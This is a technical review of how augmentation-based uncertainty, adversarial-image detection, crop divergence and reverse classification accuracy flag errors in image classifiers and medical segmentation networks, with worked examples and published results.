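The most useful single alteration for noisy photographs was a slight blur. A score based on the blurred copy alone reached 0.878, against 0.753 for the margin. The blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its eight neighbours. If the noise varies independently from pixel to pixel, the blur cuts the noise's standard deviation by about 36% but hardly changes a shape that covers many pixels. Blurring therefore removes much more of the support for a label that came from the noise than for one that came from the object.

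Two invented photographs show why the margin cannot do the same job. The logits are for frog, truck and cat.

| Noisy photograph of | Original logits | Logits after blurring | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| a frog | (5, 3, 0) | (4.8, 3.1, 0) | frog, kept |
| a truck | (5, 3, 0) | (3.4, 4.2, 0) | frog, flips to truck |

The original logits are identical, so no score computed from them can show which label is wrong, but the blurred copies can. The redundancy condition therefore fails here. Stability did not help on blurred photographs, probably because none of the six alterations can restore detail that a blur has removed.

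### Over-confidence and the need for labelled noise

Kalita and Singh also fitted a model that combines the stability measures with ordinary confidence scores, and recorded how much the stability measures raised its AUROC. The gain grew with over-confidence (the average top probability minus the accuracy), with a rank correlation of 0.88 across the 19 kinds of damage. Noise caused the most over-confidence, 0.38 on average, as when a network is 90% confident but right only 52% of the time. It also brought the largest gain, 0.13.

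To get that gain, they fitted the model on labelled examples of the same damage that they tested it on. Someone running a classifier rarely has such examples. With other training data, most or all of the gain on noisy photographs disappeared:

| Labelled images used to fit the combination | Gain in AUROC on noise |
|---|---|
| The same kind of noise | +0.13 |
| Other damage, including other kinds of noise | +0.067 |
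| Clean images only | +0.009 |
| Other damage, with no noise | +0.002 |

On blurred photographs, a combination fitted on the other types of damage was 0.046 worse than confidence alone. A model fitted on clean images tends to give stability little weight, because stability is redundant on those images, so it doesn't rely on stability when images are noisy.

Kalita and Singh conclude that stability features help only under a shift that users have already observed and labelled. That is right for the fitted combination but seems too strong for the individual scores, because the blur score beat the margin without being fitted to labelled noisy images. Someone who knows that a camera produces noisy images could rank them by the blur score straight away, although labelled tests were needed to identify blur as the best of the six alterations. Knowing when to switch is harder, because over-confidence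 can't be measured without correct answers, and the combined score does worse than the margin on clean images.

Ordinary confidence may be better for detecting that the images have changed, even where it is a poor guide to which predictions are wrong. A distribution-shift alarm had a balanced accuracy of 0.94 with maximum softmax probability, 0.76 with label stability and 0.72 with the combined score, where 0.5 is chance. With a threshold set on clean images, the no-flip certificate was still safe on damaged photographs, since none of those it covered flipped, but it was almost useless because it covered at most 0.8% of them.

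### Images altered by an attacker

An adversarial attack makes small, targeted changes to an image's pixels so that the network mislabels it. Kalita and Singh ran a standard attack at three strengths, changing each pixel by at most 2, 4 or 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. Before the experiment, they predicted that stability would detect attacked images better than confidence. The table gives the AUROC for telling attacked images from clean ones.

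| Score | Budget 2 | Budget 4 | Budget 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.370 | 0.105 | 0.023 |
| Label stability | 0.761 | 0.774 | 0.709 |
| Combined score | 0.829 | 0.800 | 0.726 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.723 | 0.800 | 0.875 |
| Embedding displacement | 0.914 | 0.936 | 0.888 |

Softmax falls far below chance because the attack makes the network assign a very high probability to the wrong class. At the largest budget, the top probability is almost always higher for an attacked image than for a clean one. The combined score beat softmax in all 42 runs at every budget. It was also much better at finding mistakes in a mixture of clean and attacked images, with an AUROC of 0.87 against 0.32 for softmax at the smallest budget.

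Embedding displacement did better still. It uses the same six alterations but measures how far they move the network's last internal representation of the image, the one it computes class scores from. It can therefore detect changes that leave the label and the top probability the same. The combined score, by contrast, weakened as the attack budget grew, plausibly because a stronger attack gives the wrong label a margin that mild alterations can't overturn.

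These results apply to an attacker who ignores the check. An attacker who also optimises for stability can evade the check, but then rarely changes the label.

In *Natural and Adversarial Error Detection using Invariance to Image Transformations*, Bahat, Irani and Shakhnarovich (2019) had already found the same contrast between attacks and ordinary mistakes. They applied the divergence from the 2018 proposal to images and their mirror images, which detected attacked images with an AUROC between 0.94 and 0.98 on three classifiers. For ordinary mistakes on ImageNet, a divergence score was barely better than softmax (0.852 against 0.842).

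Bahat and colleagues also tested classifiers that another group had fine-tuned partly on attacked images. On these classifiers, the divergence was slightly worse than softmax at finding ordinary mistakes, scoring 0.801 to softmax's 0.813 on STL-10 and 0.825 to its 0.842 on CIFAR-100.

The combined score also had no advantage on unfamiliar images. When Kalita and Singh gave the CIFAR-10 networks photographs of house numbers, the combined score flagged them with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.890 for softmax. On photographs from CIFAR-100, the two scores were nearly equal, at 0.844 and 0.853 respectively.

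### Retinal scans with stable wrong labels

OCTMNIST contains small cross-sectional scans of the retina in four classes: normal, abnormal blood vessel growth, swelling caused by diabetes, and drusen (deposits under the retina). Kalita and Singh trained final layers for seven frozen networks on these scans. The networks were only 57% to 66% accurate, but their predicted labels stayed the same under 91% to 94% of the alterations.

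Label stability can reveal little about accuracy. One of these networks, ResNet-18, was right 86.4% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 62.9% of the time on the retinal scans, yet its label stability was almost the same on both, at 0.912 and 0.913. Excluding the two-degree rotation, which leaves such small scans unchanged, would lower its stability on the scans only to about 0.90.

Kalita and Singh summarise a whole network by subtracting its average combined score from its accuracy. For ResNet-18, this gap was −0.058 on CIFAR-10 and −0.301 on the retinal scans. The average combined score was above 0.91 for every network and dataset in this comparison, so the gap mostly depends on the error rate. A large negative gap means many predictions are wrong but stable. The gap can't be used as a warning once the network is in use, because computing accuracy requires labels.

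The results were similar for ranking individual scans. For the four convolutional networks, label stability separated correct from wrong labels with an AUROC of 0.616. Softmax was clearly better at 0.778, though well below its 0.883 on CIFAR-10.

Further training did not support poor adaptation to medical images as the main cause, although the frozen layers had learned from ordinary photographs. Fine-tuning all the layers of two networks raised accuracy by about ten percentage points but left gaps of −0.12 to −0.16. A ResNet-18 trained only on retinal scans was right 75.3% of the time, and its labels were even more stable, at 0.953. When its accuracy during training matched the frozen version's, its gap was −0.331, slightly larger than the frozen version's −0.308.

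The difference in class frequencies between the training and test sets explains more. In the training set, 47.2% of scans were normal and 8.0% showed drusen, whereas the test set had equal numbers of all four classes. Networks trained on these scans rarely predicted the rare classes. The frozen ResNet-18 recognised 12% of the drusen scans, and its wrong labels for them were as stable as its other labels.

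A classifier's logit for a class depends on how well the scan fits the class and, through a roughly constant term, on how common the class was in training. In this training set, that term is higher for normal than for drusen by log(0.472/0.080), or 1.77. Brightening or blurring the scan changes the fit but not this difference, so the difference is a shared error in the sense used earlier.

The correction multiplies each probability by the class's frequency in the new data, divides it by the training frequency, and rescales the results to add up to one. Here is an invented drusen scan that the network calls normal:

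| Class | Share of training scans | Network's probability | Probability × 0.25 / training share | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 47.2% | 0.60 | 0.318 | 0.24 |
| Vessel growth | 34.4% | 0.08 | 0.058 | 0.04 |
| Diabetic swelling | 10.5% | 0.05 | 0.119 | 0.09 |
| Drusen | 8.0% | 0.27 | 0.844 | 0.63 |

Over 33 runs, this correction narrowed the average gap by about 40%, from −0.264 to −0.162, and raised the share of drusen scans recognised from 14% to 53%. But the correction used the true frequencies in the test set, which a clinic would seldom know. With frequencies estimated from the unlabelled scans, the gap narrowed by only about 15%, to −0.224.

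Kalita and Singh then reproduced the effect on CIFAR-10 by removing 98% of the bird and cat photographs from the data used to train a final layer. The share of birds and cats classified correctly fell from 77% to 9%, while label stability on those photographs fell only from 0.87 to 0.82. The gap widened from −0.060 to −0.175, and correcting the class frequencies narrowed it to −0.083.

So skewed class frequencies can cause stable mistakes, but they are not the only cause on the retinal scans. The frozen networks still had gaps of about −0.10 to −0.13 on validation scans with the same class frequencies as the training set, and the study does not explain these gaps.

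### Chest X-rays and the meaning of failure

A comparison on 25,596 chest X-rays seems to be strong evidence against augmentation variance. In *SpatialUQ*, Mahbub, Biswas and colleagues (2026) studied a network that gives a separate probability for each of 14 diseases. They computed augmentation variance over ten copies of each X-ray, randomly rotated by up to ten degrees and slightly rescaled. They left out mirror images because it matters which side of the chest a finding is on.

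They also proposed their own score. To compute it, they cut the image into four quarters and a central crop, enlarge each to full size and average the five predictions. The score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of the Kullback-Leibler divergence, between this average and the prediction for the whole image.

A prediction counts as a failure if its Brier score is in the worst quarter of the test set. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the 14 probabilities and the correct answers, which are 1 if the disease is present and 0 if it is absent. This definition makes exactly 25% of predictions failures, however good the network is. Mahbub and colleagues repeated the test with the worst half and the worst tenth. The table gives the AUROC for detecting failures under each definition.

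| Score | Worst half | Worst quarter | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation variance | 0.599 | 0.584 | 0.579 |
| Variance over the five crops | 0.605 | 0.610 | 0.624 |
| Whole image against average crop | 0.770 | 0.784 | 0.823 |
| Five-network ensemble | 0.798 | 0.813 | 0.856 |
| Trained combination | 0.817 | 0.832 | 0.871 |
| Entropy of one network | 0.194 | 0.177 | 0.132 |

Augmentation variance stayed between 0.58 and 0.60, while the ensemble reached 0.80 to 0.86. The two crop scores use the same copies, so the difference between them comes from what they measure. If the model assigns a disease a probability of 0.9 on the whole image and 0.6 on every crop, the variance over the crops is zero, but the prediction has shifted by 0.3.

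The definition of failure corresponds only loosely to a wrong diagnosis. A network that gave every disease a probability of 0.5 would have a Brier score of 0.25 on every image. This network's median was 0.517, and the threshold for failure was 0.561. Hernia was present in only 86 images, yet its average Brier score was 0.94, so the network must have given almost every patient a high probability of hernia. To compensate for the rarity of diseases, training weighted positive cases more heavily, which tends to inflate probabilities. The failures may therefore be largely the images with the most inflated probabilities, whether or not the network ranked the diseases sensibly.

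Inflated probabilities would also explain the strange result for entropy. A probability near 1 for an absent disease has low entropy and a large squared error, so the worst predictions look the most certain. Reversing the entropy score would give it an AUROC of 0.823 for the worst quarter, higher than the ensemble's.

This matters for the trained combination, an error predictor that Mahbub and colleagues fitted on labelled failures using entropy, top confidence and two measures of the crop shift. Such a model can learn to treat low entropy as a sign of error. Leaving out entropy lowered its AUROC by 0.044, while leaving out the crop divergence lowered it by 0.005. On the three networks trained on these X-rays, the combination scored 0.832, 0.871 and 0.831, and reversed entropy alone would have scored 0.823, 0.879 and 0.831. Most of what the model learned from the labels seems to be whether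 high or low entropy signals an error.

The ensemble result is also hard to interpret. Its score of 0.813 is based on the mean entropy over five networks, but five networks trained with the same random seeds as the ensemble's members had entropy scores between 0.167 and 0.177 when tested one at a time. It is unclear how averaging five scores that each rank failures backwards could produce 0.813, and the study does not explain it. A reversed sign in the ensemble score would give a value of about this size. The variance between the networks, which measures their disagreement, scored 0.658 against 0.584 for augmentation variance, a much smaller advantage than the headline comparison suggests.

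The crop score, like stability under noise, did best where the network's confidence was misleading. On ImageNet, where failure meant a wrong top label, the crop score reached 0.641 to 0.717, while confidence reached 0.913 to 0.923. Its performance also depended on the size of the finding. With failure defined separately for each disease, it scored 0.979 for pneumonia, which can spread through much of the lung, but 0.368 for nodules, which are small spots. Using 16 smaller crops raised the nodule result to 0.589.

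The crop score was weaker on X-rays from other sources. It fell to 0.708 on one collection and 0.614 on another, where its rank correlation with the Brier score was only 0.027. Mahbub and colleagues recommend checking this correlation before using the score, and distrusting the score if the correlation is below about 0.15. The check is sensible, but computing the Brier score requires labelled X-rays from the new source.

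## Outlining organs in medical scans: augmentation variance and reverse classification

A segmentation network gives every pixel of an image a label, such as "liver" or "not liver", and the labelled pixels form an outline of the organ. In a three-dimensional scan it labels voxels, the small cubes that make up the volume. Few outlines are entirely right or entirely wrong, so researchers usually grade them with the Dice score, which compares the predicted region A with an expert's region B:

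Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

The Dice score ranges from 0 for regions that don't overlap to 1 for identical regions. The same boundary error lowers the score more for small structures. If a network outlines a square organ one pixel too tightly on every side, the score is 0.95 for an organ 40 pixels wide and 0.78 for one 10 pixels wide.

A hospital may want to know which parts of an outline to check, or which scans an expert should outline again. Augmentation variance can help with both, because it gives a value at every pixel, and users can combine these values into one score per scan. Reverse classification, which is related to the round-trip check, gives only a score for the whole outline.

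### From a map of disagreement to one score

After undoing any flip or rotation on the outputs, the program can compute the variance or entropy of the predictions for the augmented copies at each pixel. The result is a map the size of the scan, so ranking scans requires reducing each map to a single number.

That last step can spoil a good map. In the invented grid below, the network has outlined a small organ in four altered copies of a scan, and each cell shows in how many of the four it labelled that pixel as organ.

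| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a share p of the copies labels a pixel as organ, the variance at that pixel is p(1 − p). The variance is 0.25 at the eight pixels where the copies split evenly, 0.19 at the four corners and zero everywhere else. The sum over the grid is 2.75, all of it from the edge. Disagreement about the exact edge is normal and often matters little to the person using the outline.

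A larger organ has a longer edge, which raises the summed variance. If the central block is four pixels wide instead of two, with the same kind of border, the sum rises to 4.75, although the network is no less sure of any part of the organ. Now suppose the scan with the small organ also has a two-by-two-pixel patch elsewhere that the network labels as organ in half of the copies. This patch might be a real mistake, but it adds only 1.0 to the sum.

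| Scan | Sum of variance | Sum divided by average organ area | Highest sum in any 2 × 2 window |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small organ | 2.75 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Large organ | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.69 |
| Small organ with a doubtful patch | 3.75 | 0.34 | 1.00 |

A user who ranked these scans by the sum would check the large organ first. Dividing by area overcorrects because area grows faster than the edge. The small organ then looks less reliable than the large one. The highest window score identifies the doubtful patch and is the same for the two ordinary organs. It would work less well if the mistake were a thin strip along the border.

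In *VALUES*, a framework for testing uncertainty methods in segmentation, Kahl, Lüth and colleagues (2024) found that summed uncertainty also rose with the size of lung nodules, which are small growths in the lung. For nodules they therefore used two other rules. One takes the highest total uncertainty in any window ten voxels wide. The other averages only the voxels whose uncertainty is above a threshold, which they set from the typical size of the nodules in the validation scans. For example, if nodules fill 5% of the volume, the threshold is the 95th percentile of the uncertainty values.

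Kahl and colleagues used disagreement between predictions on altered copies of a scan to pick out nodules unlike those in the training data. The window rule did better at detecting malignant nodules when the network had been trained on benign ones (AUROC 0.86, versus 0.70 for the threshold rule), but the threshold rule did better on nodules with an unfamiliar texture (0.67 versus 0.59). Kahl and colleagues recommend comparing the rules for each new task, which takes little extra computation because both use the same maps.

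### Scans as moved and noisy observations

Augmentation at test time was already a common way to improve accuracy when Wang, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Aleatoric uncertainty estimation with test-time augmentation for medical image segmentation*, gave it a mathematical basis. They described a scan X as one of many that the scanner could have produced of the same anatomy:

X = T(X₀) + e

The method treats a scan as a hidden image X₀ in some standard position, moved by T (a flip, rotation or scaling), with noise e added. The true T and e are unknown, but a developer can say which values are plausible. A fetal head, for example, may lie at any angle. To make one prediction, the program draws a plausible T and e at random, subtracts the noise, reverses T, runs the network on the result and applies T to the output. It repeats this N times to get N outlines, then labels each pixel by majority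 vote.

Their uncertainty measure is the entropy of the votes. If 5 of 20 outlines label a pixel as brain, the shares are 0.25 and 0.75 and the entropy is 0.56. Because each outline contributes only a label, the measure does not reflect how confident the network was. If the network labels a pixel as brain in every copy with a probability of only 0.55, the entropy is still zero.

Wang and colleagues tested this on two tasks. The first was outlining the brain in MRI slices of 60 fetuses between 19 and 33 weeks, with 1,180 slices from 16 of the fetuses used for testing. The second was outlining tumours in three-dimensional MRI scans from 285 brain tumour studies, with 50 studies used for testing. They altered the images with flips, rotations by any angle, size changes of up to 20% and faint noise. They used 20 copies for the fetal brains and 40 for the tumours, because accuracy stopped improving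 at about those numbers.

The comparison method was test-time dropout, which runs the unaltered scan through the network repeatedly, each time switching off parts of it at random (here with a probability of 0.5). Many researchers use the spread of the outputs as a measure of model uncertainty.

| Network and task | Single pass | Dropout | Augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-Net, fetal brain | 91.9 | 92.0 | 92.9 |
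| 3D U-Net, brain tumour | 88.4 | 88.5 | 89.4 |

The table gives the average Dice score in percent for networks trained on altered scans. Augmentation at test time added about one point, and dropout added almost nothing. Networks trained without altered scans gained slightly more from augmentation, 1.4 points for the fetal brains and 1.3 for the tumours. On the 28-pixel medical images described earlier, averaging over altered copies usually reduced accuracy. One explanation was that those networks had never trained on such copies, but that doesn't hold in general, because the networks here that trained without altered scans still improved.

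Wang and colleagues plotted the share of wrong pixels at each level of uncertainty. With dropout, this error rate rose steeply at low uncertainty, so many pixels were wrong even though the repeated passes nearly agreed. With augmentation, it rose more slowly. On the tumour scans, the error rate under dropout hardly changed once the uncertainty exceeded 0.2, while under augmentation it kept rising. In the example maps, dropout marked mainly the border of the outline as uncertain and showed little uncertainty inside regions that the network had wrongly included or missed. Augmentation marked more of those regions as uncertain, which may explain the difference.

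They also computed one score per structure, the standard deviation of the outlined volume over the copies divided by its mean. For example, volumes of 90, 100, 100 and 110 millilitres give a score of 0.07. The score rose with the error (1 − Dice) for both dropout and augmentation, but more steeply for augmentation, which they took as evidence that augmentation indicates error better. The steeper slope is weak evidence, because multiplying the dropout score by a constant would also steepen its slope without improving its ranking of the scans. They report no correlation coefficients for either method. The score also misses changes in an outline's position that leave its volume the same.

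The pixel-level plots support augmentation better, but they cover one network per task and show the advantage only as a difference between curves.

### Data uncertainty or model uncertainty

Wang and colleagues regarded their signal as data uncertainty, meaning uncertainty that even an ideal network could not remove. In their view, the patient's position and the noise are properties of the scan, and the spread of predictions reflects how much the output depends on them. An earlier study of retinal photographs had made the same claim, and a later study claimed the opposite. Kahl and colleagues point out that none of the three studies had tested its claim.

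They argue that the spread reflects model uncertainty, which is defined as uncertainty that more training data would remove. During training, the developer shows the network altered copies of each scan along with the correct outline, so a network that has learned perfectly gives the same output for every copy of a training scan. If the outputs for copies of a new scan disagree, that scan must differ in some way from the training data. Adding it to the training set and retraining would remove the disagreement.

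Real ambiguity leaves a different trace. If experts disagree about a blurred border, the network learns to give the border pixels intermediate probabilities, and it does so for every copy. The two parts add up:

entropy of the average = average entropy + disagreement

The average entropy is the mean of the copies' own entropies, and the disagreement, also called mutual information, is the total entropy minus that average. The two vessel pixels from the earlier example have the same total entropy, 0.69. For the pixel where every copy gives 0.55, all of it is average entropy. For the pixel where half the copies give 1.0 and half give 0.1, the average entropy is 0.16 and the disagreement is 0.53. Kahl and colleagues attribute the average entropy to the data and the disagreement to the model.

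Wang and colleagues computed entropy from the labels predicted for the augmented copies of a scan. A single label has no entropy, so the entropy they measured came entirely from disagreement between copies. By the newer argument, this was model uncertainty, although they called it aleatoric uncertainty.

The argument is most convincing for flips. A mirrored scan contains the same information as the original, so an ideal network would give matching outputs. Added noise destroys some information, so even an ideal network might give different probabilities at a faint border from one copy to the next. Disagreement across noisy copies could therefore partly reflect data uncertainty.

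Kahl and colleagues tested the two readings on data where they knew, or had created, both kinds of uncertainty. They generated three-dimensional images of spheres with blurred borders, which three simulated raters outlined differently, and then changed the shapes, shades and positions to make unfamiliar test images. They also used scans of 901 lung nodules, each outlined by four radiologists. For street scenes, they trained networks on images from a video game, swapped some class labels at random to create ambiguity, and used photographs of real streets as the unfamiliar images. They made the altered copies by flipping the images, with and without added noise, which gave 16 copies of each three-dimensional image and 4 of each street scene.

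A measure of data uncertainty should be high where raters disagree, and a measure of model uncertainty should separate unfamiliar images from familiar ones. The table shows the correlation with rater disagreement on familiar images and the AUROC for detecting unfamiliar ones. These results use the threshold rule for shapes and nodules and a plain sum for street scenes.

| Images | Correlation, average entropy | Correlation, disagreement of copies | AUROC, average entropy | AUROC, disagreement of copies |
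|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated shapes | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| Nodules, new texture | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| Nodules, malignant | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Street scenes | 0.26 | −0.16 | 0.67 | 0.94 |

In every row, average entropy matches the raters better than disagreement between copies does, while disagreement is better at detecting unfamiliar images, as expected if it reflects model uncertainty. The AUROC of 0.16 arises because some of the familiar shapes were blurred and the unfamiliar ones were not, so average entropy tended to be higher for the familiar shapes. Disagreement between copies also behaved much like disagreement within an ensemble of five networks, an established measure of model uncertainty. On the street scenes, the ensemble scored 0.90 and dropout only 0.51.

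The separation is much less clear on real scans. On the nodules, disagreement between copies correlated with the radiologists' disagreement almost as strongly as average entropy did, probably because both concentrate at the border. With the window rule, average entropy detected malignant nodules as well as disagreement did (0.87 against 0.86). The evidence supports calling the signal mainly model uncertainty, but a map of a real organ won't show which kind of uncertainty produced a given bright edge.

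### An unfamiliar scene can still have a good outline

The signal's name doesn't determine how well it finds bad outlines, because outlines fail for both reasons. Kahl and colleagues tested this separately with risk-coverage curves, using 1 − Dice as the error of each image. The two tasks differ clearly on the street scenes. Each score is again a sum over all pixels.

| Score | AUROC for real photographs among game images | Area under the risk-coverage curve, game images (lower is better) |
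|---|---|---|
| Softmax, single pass | 0.70 | 0.242 |
| Altered copies, entropy of the average | 0.70 | 0.243 |
| Altered copies, disagreement | 0.94 | 0.261 |
| Five networks, entropy of the average | 0.72 | 0.240 |
| Five networks, disagreement | 0.90 | 0.257 |

Disagreement between altered copies was the best signal that a scan came from an unfamiliar source, but it was the worst at identifying poor segmentations. For that task, its area was only a little better than the roughly 0.28 that a random order would give, while a perfect order would give about 0.19. The entropy of the average prediction over the copies did no better than one ordinary pass through the network, which matches much of the evidence from photograph classification.

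The random label swaps explain part of this. Many of the failures came from the ambiguity they introduced, and a network that has learned the ambiguity gives every copy the same uncertain answer. On lung nodules, where the labels had not been altered, disagreement was the best of the three measures for finding poor outlines. Over all the datasets, ensembles were best at finding failures, and augmentation was nearly as good without training five networks. Someone choosing a measure for a new task can't rely on either result alone and needs some labelled scans from that task.

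### Handing uncertain pixels to a reviewer

*Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation* compares rules for choosing which individual pixels to send to a human reviewer. It argues that researchers produce uncertainty maps without deciding how they should be used. The task is to trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina. The main dataset, DRIVE, has 20 photographs for training and validation and 20 for testing.

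The study compares the variance over six flipped and rotated versions with the disagreement over 30 dropout passes. It tests three rules on each signal. A global rule hands over every pixel whose uncertainty exceeds a fixed threshold. An adaptive rule hands over a fixed share of each image, starting with the most uncertain pixels. The remaining rule also uses the network's ordinary confidence. For a pixel with uncertainty u and probability p of being vessel, it computes

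s = u × (1 − 2|p − 0.5|)

and hands over the pixels with the highest s. Of two pixels with a variance of 0.04, one with a probability of 0.55 gets a score of 0.036 and one with 0.85 gets 0.012. The rule therefore sends the reviewer pixels that are both unstable and close to a coin toss.

| Rule | Dropout: pixels handed over | Dropout: fall in error rate | Augmentation: pixels handed over | Augmentation: fall in error rate |
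|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | 33.4% | 26.5% | 13.2% | 55.1% |
| Adaptive | 25.0% | 42.4% | 25.0% | 79.5% |
| With confidence | 10.9% | 48.8% | 12.1% | 55.1% |

In the best case, augmentation with the adaptive rule, the error rate fell from 6.4% over all pixels to 1.3% over the pixels the system kept. By these figures, the quarter of pixels sent to the reviewer contained about 85% of all mistakes, which is a strong result. However, about 78% of the pixels sent were already correct. Vessels fill only 10% to 15% of a retinal photograph, so the reviewer would also have to look at an area larger than all the vessels together.

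Augmentation variance detected wrong pixels better than dropout, but the size of its advantage is uncertain. In the main comparison, its AUROC was 0.881 and dropout's was 0.722, a lead of 0.16. In a later comparison of running time, the same 30 dropout passes scored 0.838, which would reduce the lead to 0.04. The study includes no explanation for the difference. The time for those passes also changed, from 2.65 seconds to 1.42, but augmentation was faster than either at 0.86 seconds.

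A more important gap is that the study doesn't test the probabilities from the single ordinary pass alone as a signal of error. It gives that pass an AUROC of 0.5, as if it carried no information about its own errors, although its probabilities show which pixels are close to 50/50. When 10% of pixels went to review, adding confidence to the dropout signal increased the fall in error rate from 14.7% to 38.6%. This suggests the ordinary probabilities are a strong signal here, and without that test it is impossible to tell how much the six altered copies add.

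Temperature scaling, a standard correction that divides all logits by one fitted constant, didn't help. For augmentation, the AUROC stayed at 0.881 and the average calibration error rose from 0.035 to 0.039.

The study also tested two collections of retinal photographs from other sources, one of them from children. The Dice score fell from 0.79 to 0.73, but the AUROC for wrong pixels barely changed, from 0.850 to 0.846 and 0.835. Artificial damage had a larger effect. Mild noise and blur cut the Dice score from 0.76 to 0.52 and the AUROC from 0.77 to 0.65, and the adaptive rule then lowered the error rate by 8% instead of 46%. These results contradict the study's conclusion that the signal is most reliable on unfamiliar data, where it matters most. It is unclear which signal these tests used, and their figures for undamaged DRIVE images don't match the main results for augmentation. They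 show that some uncertainty signal worked almost as well with a different camera and different patients, but much worse on degraded images.

When the network misses a thin vessel in all six versions, the predictions there have almost no variance, so the reviewer is not alerted. According to the study, these confident misses are the errors that matter most in screening, and no rule based on uncertainty can catch them.

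Kahl and colleagues doubt that referring single pixels to a clinician is useful, since clinicians normally judge whole images. The retinal study did not involve clinicians, so it didn't test this. Its approach seems easier to justify for interactive software, where a user corrects the marked parts of an outline, than for screening, where someone must decide whether to trust the whole image.

### Testing an outline by training on it

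Comparing predictions across altered copies of a scan can't reveal an error that appears in all of them. In *Reverse Classification Accuracy*, Valindria, Lavdas and colleagues (2017) proposed a check that compares the predicted outline with known outlines of other people's organs. It belongs with the round-trip checks because it uses a second model to get from the prediction back to known data, though that data is a set of labelled reference scans instead of the original input.

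The check treats the predicted outline as if it were correct and uses it as the only training example for a new, small model, the reverse classifier. This model then outlines the same organ in a set of reference scans for which experts have already drawn the answer. If the original outline was good, the reverse classifier should do well on at least some of the references. If the outline covered half the liver and part of the stomach, it should do badly on all of them. The estimated quality is the best Dice score over the references:

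estimated Dice = max over k of Dice(reverse outline of scan k, expert outline of scan k)

Averaging would not work, because a model trained on a single scan fails on most people whose anatomy looks different. Three invented cases with four references show how the maximum behaves.

| Predicted outline | Ref. 1 | Ref. 2 | Ref. 3 | Ref. 4 | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.87 |
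| Bad | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Good, in a patient unlike the references | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.45 |

Valindria and colleagues tried three kinds of reverse classifier. The most successful, the single atlas, stretches the new scan until it lines up with the reference scan and carries the predicted outline along, so it isn't a trained classifier in the usual sense. The others were a random forest, which classifies each voxel by a vote among 50 decision trees, and a neural network with fewer weights than usual so that it could learn from one scan.

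The data were whole-body MRI scans of 35 healthy volunteers with expert outlines of 15 organs and bones, 525 structures in all. Three segmentation methods produced the outlines to check, so each reverse classifier has three results. The last column shows results from a later experiment with a fitted correction.

| Reverse classifier | Correlation with true Dice | Average error of the estimate | Average error after a fitted correction |
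|---|---|---|---|
| Single atlas | 0.955–0.973 | 0.051–0.067 | 0.048–0.089 |
| Random forest | 0.828–0.881 | 0.120–0.168 | 0.065–0.105 |
| Small neural network | 0.721–0.773 | 0.209–0.252 | 0.049–0.104 |

An average error of 0.05 to 0.07 is small enough to be useful. When Valindria and colleagues sorted the outlines into bad (a Dice score below 0.6), medium and good (0.8 or more), the single-atlas estimates put 81% to 89% of them in the right category. Unlike augmentation variance, the estimate is on the same scale as the Dice score, and with the single atlas it needed no calibrator.

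The correlations somewhat overstate how well the method works. They pool 15 structures of very different difficulty, so simply predicting high scores for livers, which usually go well, and low scores for adrenal glands, which usually go badly, would also give a positive correlation. Empty outlines raise the correlations further. One of the segmentation methods, a neural network, often found no adrenal gland, which gives a true Dice score of zero. The reverse classifier then has no labelled voxels to learn from, so it also scores zero. Leaving out all structures with a true score of zero lowered the single atlas's correlation for that network from 0.973 to 0.892. The average error rose only from 0.052 to 0.065, and is the better summary.

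None of the outlines of major organs such as the liver and heart had failed, so Valindria and colleagues created failures by limiting one segmentation method to shallow decision trees. The single atlas still had a correlation of 0.875 and chose the right category for 92.8% of the outlines. The small neural network chose the right category for 92.4%, but its correlation was only 0.237. Its category accuracy was high because many of its estimates were zero and most of the outlines were bad.

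The check takes a lot of computation because a program must build a reverse classifier for every new scan and then apply it to every reference. In one published example with 24 references, the single atlas needed 24 alignments of whole scans, whereas the retinal study needed six network passes. That may be acceptable for an overnight run on a research archive with thousands of scans, which was one of the intended uses, but it is less suitable while a patient waits.

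### Where reverse classification goes wrong

The method needs at least one reference that resembles the new scan. Without one, a good outline in an unusual patient can get nearly the same estimate as a bad outline in an ordinary patient, as in the last row of the invented table. A missing organ, a large tumour or a different scanner setting could have this effect. At least this error sends good outlines for review rather than letting bad ones through. Adding references can only raise the maximum, which helps unusual patients but also makes a bad outline more likely to match a reference by chance. All 35 volunteers were healthy and came from one study, so the published accuracy doesn't show how often either problem would arise in a hospital.

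The opposite failure appeared with the bladder. In the experiment with deliberately poor outlines, bad bladder outlines received high estimates. Valindria and colleagues suggest that the bladder is so distinctive in these scans, because it is very bright in one of the image types, that even a poor outline taught the reverse classifier to recognise it. The classifier then outlined the bladder properly on at least one reference, which hid the error that the return step was supposed to expose. Any learned return step could hide errors this way when the correct answer is easier to learn than the error.

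The method also works much better for overlap than for distance. With random forests for both the outlines and the check, the correlation was 0.881 for the Dice score, which measures overlap. It was only 0.189 for the Hausdorff distance, the furthest that one outline strays from the other, and 0.022 for the average distance between the surfaces. These estimates were therefore close to useless for detecting a small protruding error near a nerve, which may matter more to a surgeon or radiotherapist than total overlap.

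### Learning the quality from graded examples

A learned error predictor for segmentation estimates the Dice score directly from the scan and the outline, or from features computed from them. Once trained, it needs neither altered copies nor reference scans. Valindria and colleagues discuss earlier predictors of this kind and object that training them requires bad outlines as well as good ones, each with its true score. Developers can produce bad outlines by changing the settings of a segmentation program, but they can't be sure that these resemble the failures that will occur in use. Reverse classification needs only correct outlines, which most developers already have from training the network.

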